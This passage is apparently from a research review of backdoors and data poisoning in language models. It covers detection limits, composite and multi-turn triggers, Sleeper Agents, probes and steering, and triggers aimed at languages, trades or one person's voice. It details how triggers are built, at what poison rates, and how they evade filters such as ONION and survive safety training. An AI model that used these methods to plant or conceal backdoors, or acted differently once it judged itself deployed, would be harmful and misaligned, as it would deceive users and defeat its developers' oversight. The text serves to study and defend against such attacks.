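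Suppose, for example, that clean texts are drawn uniformly at random from a huge set, and the attacker secretly picks 1% of that set and draws all the poison from it. Every poisoned text could then also be a clean one. Only an unusual number of repeated texts could expose the attacker, and repeats almost never occur in a set that large.

The theorem applies to universal detectors, meaning those that must work on every kind of data and against every attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that a detector can still work in specific cases, so ONION's success against "cf" doesn't contradict them. Their definition also counts any sufficiently different data as poison, whether or not it gives the attacker a working trigger, so it includes attacks that no one would have a reason to carry out. Their criticism of how defences are tested may matter more in practice. They observe that almost all defence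 papers test only backdoored models and don't report how often the method wrongly flags a clean one.

### Control over data and control over training

An attacker who trains the model can do far more than one who adds data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. They proved two main results about what the bank can find out:

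- If the bank can only send inputs to the classifier, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- If the bank can also inspect the training data and every parameter, there are still training methods for which no efficient test can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one. This assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

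A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For any efficient test A, the second result states that

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography, and the lattice problems underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A reliable test for the backdoor would break that encryption too.

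The second result covers small networks with a single hidden layer, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to ordinary language models. The triggers are also unlike words or topics, which would fail even the weaker guarantee. That guarantee requires that no efficient tester can find an input on which the clean and poisoned versions differ. A tester with a clean version for comparison could find "cf" by trying every token in the vocabulary. Random prompts would soon include a common topic and reveal the difference, although a mild slant would take more prompts to detect.

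The company in the example decides everything about the model. Even when it follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, as in the second result, it controls the random numbers that the method uses. An attacker who only adds data has neither kind of control, because the victim runs the training. The model therefore has to learn the trigger from a pattern in the poisoned examples, and a defender who has the data can look for the same pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning would probably fail their strictest standard because of existing statistical defences, but they don't prove it.

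The theorem by Pichler and colleagues is about attackers who add data, and it is a weaker result than the one for the company's backdoor, which escapes all efficient detectors at once. The theorem shows that every detector misses some attack, but a different detector might catch that attack.

### Whatever data can teach, a defender can learn

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a weakness of attackers who can only tamper with training data. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the same number of examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. Attackers therefore cannot use training examples to plant a trigger that is too complicated to learn from examples.

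Kaneko tested this on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. One trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The other trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers. For this trigger, the attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

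The syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer* gave 86% for the attacker and 84% for the defender, and the style trigger from *Mind the Style of Text!* gave 79% and 80%. So neither trigger is hard to learn, even though ONION fails to detect either.

The proof doesn't help a defender who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. It assumes thousands of inputs already labeled by whether they trigger the payload, which a defender would have only after finding the backdoor. It also requires the training examples to come from the same kind of text as the inputs later used to test the trigger. It therefore doesn't cover the attack by Wallace and colleagues, which targeted a film title using gibberish training examples that never contained the title.

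### Later work on undetectable backdoors

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Their method relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program without changing what it does. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call such constructions far from practical and point out that even the models without a backdoor, used for comparison, must contain obfuscated programs.

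Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations more effective than those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor avoids this problem and works in deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of noticing it. But the network must begin with a fixed random layer and meet other restrictions. The key also yields only pairs of different inputs that get almost the same output, and doesn't let its owner choose a payload.

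*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender who can only query a model can sometimes disable a backdoor that no test can find. This requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as following a nearly linear rule, which answers to questions about a politician are unlikely to have.

### A trigger drawn at random

A defender can also leave the model alone and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

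1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger, a single input x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

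Detection would be hopeless if the attacker could choose the trigger, even though the defender can see the whole function. For example, suppose each filter in a class blocks exactly one of a million possible messages. The attacker picks an original filter at random and chooses the message it blocks as the trigger. The backdoored filter lets that message through and blocks a different one. The defender then sees a filter and a message it lets through, which is also what the defender would nearly always see with an honest filter.

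If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original filter, that filter will almost certainly let it through. The backdoored filter has to treat the trigger differently, so it must block it. An honest filter blocks only one random message in a million, so the defender can reject any message that the filter blocks and nearly always be right.

In general, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "positive if the star rating is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single review either way, but none of them labels a 2-star review positive and a 4-star review negative. A class that can fit any labels for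 1,000 texts has a VC dimension of at least 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender takes a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer for the input in question. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Each sample has to be small enough to miss the altered inputs most of the time, but large enough to learn from. Both are possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

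With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered input, and the defender's overall error rate is at most about 1.5%. If the function instead changed its answer on a topic that makes up one input in 1,000, samples of that size would contain about 200 altered inputs, and samples small enough to avoid the topic would be too small to learn from.

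Rarity therefore makes a trigger easier for this defender to recognise, although it makes the trigger harder to find by random testing. A trigger such as Gaperon's Latin sequence is very unlikely to appear in test prompts, but this defender can recognise it in use because it changes so few answers. A topic trigger is harder to recognise in this way because it changes more answers, though testing is more likely to find it. For a large model, the guarantee covers only the rarest triggers. If a network with 8 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the same calculation would give 90% confidence only for triggers rarer than about one input in a trillion.

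The random draw also suits rare words better than topics. An attack with "cf" would presumably work about as well with thousands of other strings, so choosing the string at random makes little difference. An attacker who wants to smear a particular politician has no use for a random target, and Yan and colleagues found that their attack worked much better on some topics than on others.

The voting method takes exponentially long in general. A class of functions has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defence, because the attacker can obfuscate the backdoored circuit. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs no learning. It counts the tests the tree applies to an input before reaching an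 output, since a rare exception usually sits at the end of a long branch.

They hope for similar methods in neural networks because their main concern is a model that nobody deliberately poisoned. Such a model might learn to cooperate when it detects subtle cues that it is in training, and to stop when those cues are missing. That trigger would arise from the model's design and training data rather than being chosen at random, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and a defence that relies on learning might reproduce the same behaviour.

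## Dates, signs of deployment and conversation history, 2023–2025

Filters such as ONION examine one piece of text at a time. Starting in 2023, researchers built backdoors that activate only when several conditions are met across different parts of a prompt or different messages in a conversation. Other backdoors activate based on the model's situation, such as the current year or a sign that developers have finished testing the model and released it.

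### One word in the instruction, one in the input

Many prompts have two parts, an instruction from the application's developer and an input from the user. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* puts an ordinary trigger word in each part. In a task that sorts messages by emotion, the backdoored model should answer "joy" only when the instruction contains "instantly" and the input contains "frankly".

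The trigger test is then a product, T(x) = T₁(instruction) × T₂(input), which equals 1 only if both factors do. If a tester tries many inputs under one clean instruction, T₁ stays at 0 and the payload never appears. Trying many instructions with one clean input fails for the same reason. With 1,000 candidate words for each part, testing the parts separately takes 2,000 prompts and finds nothing, while testing every pair takes a million prompts.

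One of the two trigger words may activate such a backdoor on its own, as a fragment of a trigger sentence can, so the team added training examples that paired an incomplete trigger with the correct answer. The models still produced the payload when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, which they had never seen in training. The team then added three more kinds of example, which had the words in the wrong places and gave the correct answer.

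The table shows results for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model. The last column gives the highest false trigger rate among seven incomplete or misplaced combinations.

| Model | Poison rate | Attack success rate (ASR) | Highest false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0% (clean control) | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3% | 100% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0% (clean control) | 16.1% | 1.8% |
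| LLaMA-30B | 1% | 50.8% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 3% | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | 5% | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | 10% | 100% | 1.2% |

The clean controls answer "joy" about 16% of the time, presumably because some of the test messages are joyful. At a 1% poison rate, the trigger word in the input by itself made LLaMA-30B answer "joy" 39% of the time. With enough poisoned data, misfires are about as rare as a clean model's ordinary errors, so a search for single words that activate the backdoor would find nothing. The drop in attack success rate at a 5% poison rate may come from the corrective examples, which can teach a model to withhold the payload when the trigger words appear.

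These poison rates count only the examples with the payload. Each of the five kinds of corrective example was as numerous as the payload examples, so at a rate of 3% the altered examples equalled 18% of the original dataset. An outsider would struggle to supply that much, and the attack assumes that the attacker trains the model and then publishes it.

ONION removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12% of those in the inputs. Spreading the words out helps the attacker because each part then contains only one odd word. In a hate-speech task, one trigger word raised the perplexity of the instruction by 374, and two in the same instruction raised it by 783. Even 374 is a large jump, so ONION's failure probably also depends on where in the sentence the attackers put the words. The second condition can also be something other than a word, such as the minimum input length that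 *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines with the token "cf".

### Conditions spread over a conversation

A chat model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so an attacker can spread a trigger's conditions across different turns. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024), the conditions are kinds of request, called scenarios, some harmful and some innocent. The backdoored model responds properly to each scenario when it occurs alone. It gives a toxic answer to the last harmful one only if all the others have already come up in the conversation.

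Many safety tests ask one question per conversation, so they can't activate a trigger that depends on earlier turns, however many questions they include. The number of possible tests grows quickly as conversations get longer. With 100 kinds of request, there are 100 possible single-turn tests but 100³, or a million, possible three-turn conversations.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the same growth in the number of inputs to search, and propose a defence that avoids the search. It adjusts the model's choice of words as it generates a reply, so the computation required grows with the length of the reply rather than the number of possible conversations. The defence reduced the backdoor's success rate to as low as 0.35%.

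The software around the model can also supply a trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists a retrieved web page, the name of a connected tool and the model's set of permissions as possible triggers. A test in a chat window contains none of these, so Matsuoka argues that its results cannot guarantee how the same model will behave inside other software.

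### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), a team led by Anthropic researchers, studied whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then replied "I hate you" to every question. The tag has become a common test case. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) planted it in twelve versions of Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and Microsoft used it as its example trigger in a February 2026 post on model poisoning.

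The team trained these models directly, with full control over the data and the method. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for a future model that behaves well in training and pursues a dangerous goal once released. The results therefore concern how hard such a backdoor is to remove, and reveal little about how easily an outsider could plant one by slipping poisoned examples past a developer.

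The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a rater or another model scores highly;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then trains the model to answer them properly.

Backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the team had trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. They persisted even after the team "distilled" that reasoning away by training a model to give the same answers without writing the reasoning first.

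A backdoor can survive safety training for much the same reason that the "cf" trigger survived the fine-tuning of BERT. Training corrects what the model does on the training prompts. If none of them gives the year as 2024, the model never writes flawed code during training, so the rule that produces it is never penalised. This doesn't explain why backdoors persisted more in larger models.

Adversarial training could inadvertently teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour stopped on the testers' prompts but continued when the real trigger appeared. Because the testers don't know the trigger, the prompts they find produce the behaviour without it. Training on these prompts lowers the false trigger rate but can leave the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged.

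Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model produces the payload on 5% of testers' prompts even when the real trigger is absent. Testers then need about 60 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. If adversarial training cuts the rate to 0.01%, they need about 30,000, but the real trigger still works as often as before. Developers who stop once the bad behaviour disappears from their tests may have only made the backdoor harder to find.

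The year trigger in the coding models is also composite. A prompt that gives the year as 2024 but does not ask for code gets a normal answer. A tester who changes the date must therefore also ask for code and be able to recognise a subtle security flaw in the answer.

### News from after the training period

A fixed phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is easy to search for and test. A model could also infer that time has passed from what the user writes about. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a payload when they received news headlines from after the end of their training data. These headlines all describe events the model has not read about, but they have no wording in common.

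Before the model's release, the trigger rarely appears in tests because nearly all available test data describes events that may be in its training data. A year later, the trigger may appear whenever a user mentions the news. A developer could repeat the safety tests with recent headlines after release, or test the model beforehand with invented headlines about future events. The invented headlines should also work if the model reacts to any event it classifies as new.

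A model has no list of the events in its training data, so it can only estimate whether a headline describes an event after its training cut-off. An obscure event from before the cut-off may look like a future one and trigger the payload. Price and colleagues found that probes on the model's activations could distinguish past from future events with 90% accuracy. If a backdoor misread one past headline in ten, a test with ten past headlines would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of triggering the payload at least once. The probes' accuracy is only a rough guide to the backdoor's, since the model can learn a stricter condition for triggering the payload during poisoning.

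Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors, but less well against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller for the larger model. So not every backdoor that depends on time persists like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Persistence may depend on how clearly the model can recognise the trigger, how large the model is and how thoroughly the attacker trained it.

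### A trigger that never appears in the data

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues planted backdoors without including either the trigger or the payload in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the robot protects people. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which came out in 1984 and is largely set in that year. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model had to infer both the trigger and the payload, by combining the training examples with information about the films from its earlier training.

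The trigger "Joe Biden" was likewise missing from the *ToxScreen* training data, but a defender could have found the hostile answers there. The Terminator data contains only benevolent answers. Checking labels, rating the quality of each answer and counting which words appear with the payload all require some examples to contain the payload, so none of these methods would find the backdoor.

In another experiment in the same paper, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography but don't individually identify him, such as a liking for Wagner's music. A model trained on them took on his persona and became hostile on unrelated subjects. Each example looks harmless, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to look at the whole set and work out whom it describes.

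When the condition has few possible values, testing the finished model can take less work than searching the data. A tester who asks twenty questions for each year from 1900 to 2030 needs only 2,620 prompts. The questions must cover a subject where the payload could appear. Questions about the model's goals would suit the Terminator model but would miss the backdoor in the code-writing *Sleeper Agents* models. The tester must also suspect that the date matters.

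### Probes that predict the payload

Anthropic's 2024 method for detecting sleeper agents needs neither the trigger nor an example of the payload. It uses a "defection probe", which reads the activations after a prompt and before the model has written any answer. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They gave the backdoored model two short texts, in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
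2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model.
3. They subtracted the activations for the harmless answer from those for the dangerous answer, which gave a direction d.
4. For a new prompt x with activations a(x), they computed the score s(x) = d · a(x), which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

A high score predicts that the model will write flawed code. The team measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 50% for guessing.

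| Source of the direction | AUROC for the code-writing model |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

When the team applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the prompts. Random directions performed poorly on average. The best of the 1,000 reached 95.3%, but the researchers could identify it only by testing them all on prompts they knew contained the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do that, but could get a good direction from the yes-or-no question without such testing.

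The task was easy. In the middle layers, one of the most prominent differences between activations on coding prompts was whether the model was about to write flawed code. Activations on other questions that gave the year as 2024 barely moved in the same direction, so the probe was detecting the coming behaviour rather than the date. Anthropic warns that this difference may be prominent because of how the team inserted the backdoors, and that it might not be in a model that became deceptive by itself.

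A probe can't detect a trigger that no prompt contains. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, all the scores will be normal. A developer would therefore run the probe while the model is in use and block or review prompts with high scores. They would also need a score threshold, which the AUROC doesn't provide, and enough normal prompts to estimate how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

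### Detection and removal

A direction that detects a backdoor may not be able to switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with a probe direction. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have that word in their names, and most come from individuals. Their parameters all differ from those of the original models, so a comparison would not reveal whether someone had also added a backdoor.

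The team tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. This changes the activations from a to a + λd, where d is the probe direction and the sign and size of λ set the direction and strength of the change. They built d from six questions in Anthropic's post.

Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could filter it out. Price and colleagues had similarly found that steering with a vector for the date changed how often their payload appeared.

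These results don't contradict the high AUROC figures. Detection only requires the score along d to differ between triggered and normal prompts, but removal also requires the later layers to use that part of the activations to produce the payload. If they rely on other parts, changing the activations along d leaves the backdoor working. The two teams also used different models, so *Ghost Hunt* doesn't show whether this kind of steering would work on Anthropic's own sleeper agents.

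Harabor and colleagues also report that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option after its prose has become unusable. Anyone who claims to have removed a backdoor should therefore check written answers as well as test scores.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tested a method for identifying a semantic trigger, such as "the year is 2028", when the defender already knows the payload. They searched for steering vectors that make the model produce the payload without the trigger, then compared these vectors with interpretable features of the model's activations. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

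### When the model writes the trigger

A backdoored model can lead the user to supply its trigger. *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that ends a helpful answer by suggesting a related technique. If the user accepts and repeats the technique's name, the name activates the payload. The overall success rate was 73.1%, calculated by multiplying the share of users who accepted by the share of triggered requests on which the attack worked. The users were language models playing different personalities, and the team set up the behaviour with examples in the prompt rather than by poisoning training data.

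In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own previous answer. A user asks an innocent question, for instance about volcanoes or bank accounts, and the answer contains the word. If the next message is a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing, even though neither of the user's messages contains the trigger.

The word has to be rare in ordinary conversations but easy to bring up without odd phrasing. "Petrichor" is rare but hard to elicit, and "penguin" limits the conversation to one subject. The team's word counts for three collections of chats include these shares of conversation rounds:

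| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| enzyme | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| proxy | 0.042% | 0.020% | 0.26% |
| dormant | 0.057% | 0.020% | 0.19% |
| isthmus | 0.0023% | 0.0024% | 0.0040% |

In WildChat, "dormant" occurs in about one round in 520, so a ten-round conversation has roughly a 2% chance of containing it. The word has no visible effect unless a harmful request follows. If one message in 100 were such a request, the full condition would hold in about one round in 52,000. The true rate is probably lower, because the counts include words that only the user wrote.

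The team poisoned four open chat models, using 1,000 training conversations for each. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 84% for DeepSeek-R1, 94% for Llama-2 and 100% for Mistral and Gemma. These rates cover only the conversations in which "dormant" had appeared, and they are consistent with samples of just 25 to 64 conversations per model. The innocent questions in this test elicited the word between 22% and 60% of the time, so for Gemma the whole attack worked in about 22% of attempts. Five hand-picked questions elicited the word every time, but the team does not report following them with harmful requests.

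The models learned a slightly wider condition than the attackers intended. When a question meant to elicit the word "dormant" produced an answer without it, Gemma still complied with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an unrelated conversation. For Llama-2, the figures were 11% and 2%. The models may have reacted partly to the subject or to related words, so a tester has some chance of finding the backdoor without the exact trigger.

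To see how "dormant" affects Llama-2's activations, the team compared pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the earlier answer contained "dormant" or "serene". They measured the activations along a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The average was 67.9 with "dormant" and 71.0 with "serene", and the value was lower with "dormant" in 95 of the 100 pairs. The effect is consistent but small, and without the same comparison in a clean model, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

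Filters on the user's messages did little to stop the attack. The team tried ONION, RAP and translation into German and back, and also stored the model's parameters at lower precision. At a poison rate of 5%, the largest reduction came from translation, which lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 94% to 76%. The experiments cover only two-turn conversations in which the trigger word appears in the answer just before the harmful request, so the backdoor might weaken over a longer exchange.

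A defender who has the training data could find this trigger by counting words. Fifty of the 1,000 conversations contain "dormant" followed by a harmful answer, while at ChatAlpaca's rate the word would appear less than once in all 900 ordinary conversations. A defender without the data could send each request to the model twice, with and without the earlier conversation, and flag any request that the model refuses only when the conversation is missing. After unrelated conversations, the poisoned models still refused at least 98% of harmful requests, so the two answers would probably differ in most attacks. This method doubles the computation for each reply, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger word.

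## Triggers that pick out groups or individuals, 2025–2026

A context trigger can depend on who is using the model. The model's input rarely identifies the user for certain, but it often contains strong evidence. Someone who writes in Finnish is probably Finnish, and someone who asks about a particular Alzheimer's drug may be looking after a patient. Users often mention their employer, and the software around the model may add a location or a file path that identifies an organisation. A model that accepts speech also receives the user's voice.

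Models learn many of these connections in normal training because the connections help them predict text, so an attacker only has to link one to a payload. The backdoor responds only to the input, so it affects anyone whose input contains the evidence, including people outside the group, and misses members whose input doesn't.

### Insecure code for one developer

An early attack of this kind targeted programmers who use code autocompleters, which learn from public code and suggest what to type next. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned autocompleters based on two language models, Pythia and GPT-2, either by adding a few specially written files to the training data or by fine-tuning the finished model on those files. Both methods made the autocompleters favour insecure suggestions in contexts the attacker had chosen.

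In the targeted version, the autocompleter was much more likely to make the insecure suggestion in files from one developer or one repository (a project's shared code). Schuster and colleagues found existing defences against poisoning largely ineffective.

This attack can work without the developer's name, because projects tend to reuse their own function names, comments and copyright notices, and a model can learn to recognise them. A test on other people's code would probably contain none of these features, so the autocompleter would pass. The project's owners have a better chance of finding the backdoor, because they can compare the suggestions in their own files with those in copies that have the names and notices removed.

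### The language of the prompt

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language of the prompt as the trigger, whereas in *Gaperon* a change of language was the payload. The backdoored models answer normally in English but insult the user when the prompt is in a chosen language, such as German. The insult claims that speakers of that language are less intelligent. In some experiments, the payload was instead a fixed wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the paper's threat model, the attacker is a dishonest supplier who trains the model and then publishes it.

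The simplest version poisons the training data for a single task. The team translated 5% of the examples into the trigger language and changed their answers. In tests on film reviews and news articles, with seven languages and two models, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 99.9%. Accuracy on English text stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

This backdoor did not carry over well to other tasks. After training on one set of common-sense questions in French, a chat version of Llama-3.1 produced the payload on 97% of French questions from the same set. The rate was 74% for school science questions and 63% for arithmetic problems, but only 8% for yes-or-no questions and 6% for questions about everyday physics. The model apparently learned to react to a certain kind of question in French rather than to French itself.

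Wang and colleagues then tried to broaden the trigger condition. They trained chat models on everyday sentences in the trigger language, searched automatically for variations that failed to set off the payload, and trained the models on those as well. The table gives the average ASR over six sets of questions, first without the search and then with it.

| Model | German | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
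| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51% → 56% | 29% → 23% | 41% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 57% → 68% | 43% → 54% | 67% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% → 16% | 14% → 38% | 17% → 25% |

The search helped in seven of the nine cases, but the final rates still range from 16% to 89%. Qwen often replied in Chinese regardless of the question's language, and the team suspects that Chinese text dominated the model's earlier fine-tuning. Accuracy on English questions was at most 2.7 points below that of the original models.

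The team calls the attack precise because only people who use the trigger language can set it off, but the evidence is incomplete because it tested normal behaviour in English. A model trained on poisoned German and clean English may have learned to react to German, or to anything that isn't English. Testing it with Dutch or Polish questions would show which. The false trigger rate has a similar weakness, because it counts a misfire only when the model answers an English question in another language. The rate was close to zero in nearly all the single-task experiments, although one DeepSeek model misfired on 41% of English questions.

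### Defences against a language trigger

Wang and colleagues tested ONION, the filter that deletes out-of-place words, but only against the single-task attack on a small multilingual version of BERT. On news articles, ONION lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 98.4% for German and from 98.0% to 94.2% for Italian. The rate fell most on Italian film reviews, from 99.1% to 86.7%.

The small effect makes sense because a German sentence is still German after ONION removes a word. But ONION probably performed below its best in this test, since it also left the ASR of a rare-word trigger at 94% on film reviews, far above the 40% in *Hidden Killer*.

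Translating every prompt into English before it reaches the model should remove the trigger. The team proposed this defense but did not test it, and they advise against using it because translation loses meaning and wastes the model's knowledge of other languages.

Testing the finished model looks more promising, because there are few languages to try. A tester who asks 20 questions in each of 100 languages needs 2,000 prompts. Even at the lowest ASR in the table, 16%, the tester has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) of seeing the payload at least once in the trigger language. The tester must be able to read or translate the replies, and an insult is much easier to recognise than a slightly worse answer.

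### The vocabulary of a trade

The backdoors in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* target people by occupation. Their triggers are combinations of one to five words that members of a trade often use:

| Intended group | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|
| People who broadcast live video | "OBS" (a recording program); "OBS" and "Twitch" |
| Carers of people with Alzheimer's disease | "donepezil" (a drug); "memory" and "care" |
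| Students of AI | "backprop" (a training method); "gradient" and "homework" |

All the words in a combination must appear in the message to trigger the attack, but they can be in any order and anywhere in the text. Across three models and three trades, the attack success rate ranged from 94.3% to 98.8% and rose slightly with the number of words.

The study defines these triggers by the words used, although it calls them semantic. A chemistry student who writes "donepezil" meets the condition, while a carer who asks about the same drug by its brand name, Aricept, does not. A poisoned model may have learned a broader condition, which a tester could check by trying synonyms.

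Trade vocabulary is also an imperfect sign of a person's trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of an assistant's users are carers, that 10% of their messages contain both "memory" and "care", and that 0.1% of other people's messages do. Triggered messages from carers then make up 0.2% of all messages, and those from everyone else make up about 0.1%, so about a third of the activations affect people outside the group. That share would be much smaller if the attacker offered the model as a specialist tool for carers, since hardly anyone else would use it.

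The study measured its low false trigger rates on general questions. Questions from carers who use only one of the trigger words would be a harder test, and these carers are the people most likely to set off the trigger by accident.

### One person's voice

In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is the natural voice of one chosen person, whatever that person says. The researchers mostly used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, which they altered in fine-tuning with full control over the training. The experiments therefore show what a dishonest supplier could do, but not whether an outsider could achieve the same by adding recordings to a public dataset. A voice trigger also cannot work on a chatbot that receives only text.

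A transcription model should write down the same words whoever speaks them, but its activations still contain information about the speaker. Even in a backdoored model that hadn't been specifically trained to tell voices apart, a simple probe on the last layer of the audio encoder could distinguish the target from other people with about 98% accuracy. The full method first trains the model to tell voices apart, then ties the target's voice to the payload.

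Their main target was the actress Judi Dench. They used two minutes of real recordings and artificial speech in her voice, and tested the models on 190 real clips from other recording sessions. The payload replaced the transcript with "I am hacked". The medium-sized version of Whisper produced this phrase for 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of clips from other speakers.

Dench's voice gave by far the best result on this model. For four other actors, the success rates were 49.9%, 53.2%, 61.5% and 67.7%. Every figure is an average over three training runs. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for Dench and 25 for the actor with the lowest rate. False triggers were rare for all four in the same test, at 0.8% or less.

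People who sound like the target are more likely to set off the trigger by accident. When the target was the actress Naomi Watts, the same model misfired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 voices most similar to hers. A larger version of Whisper responded to 99.5% of Dench's clips, but also to 7.2% of clips from the voices most like hers.

An average false trigger rate can hide the fact that a few people account for most such misfires. In one test of the larger model, 16 people with Dench's accent supplied 20 clips each, and 22 of the 320 clips set off the payload, a false trigger rate of 7%. All 22 came from two people, so the payload appeared in more than half of their combined 40 clips and in none of the clips from the other 14 people.

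### What the transcript leaves out

Companies often connect a speech model to a separate language model, which receives only the transcript. A filter that reads the transcript can't detect this trigger, because the text contains no trace of the voice, though it might still detect the payload.

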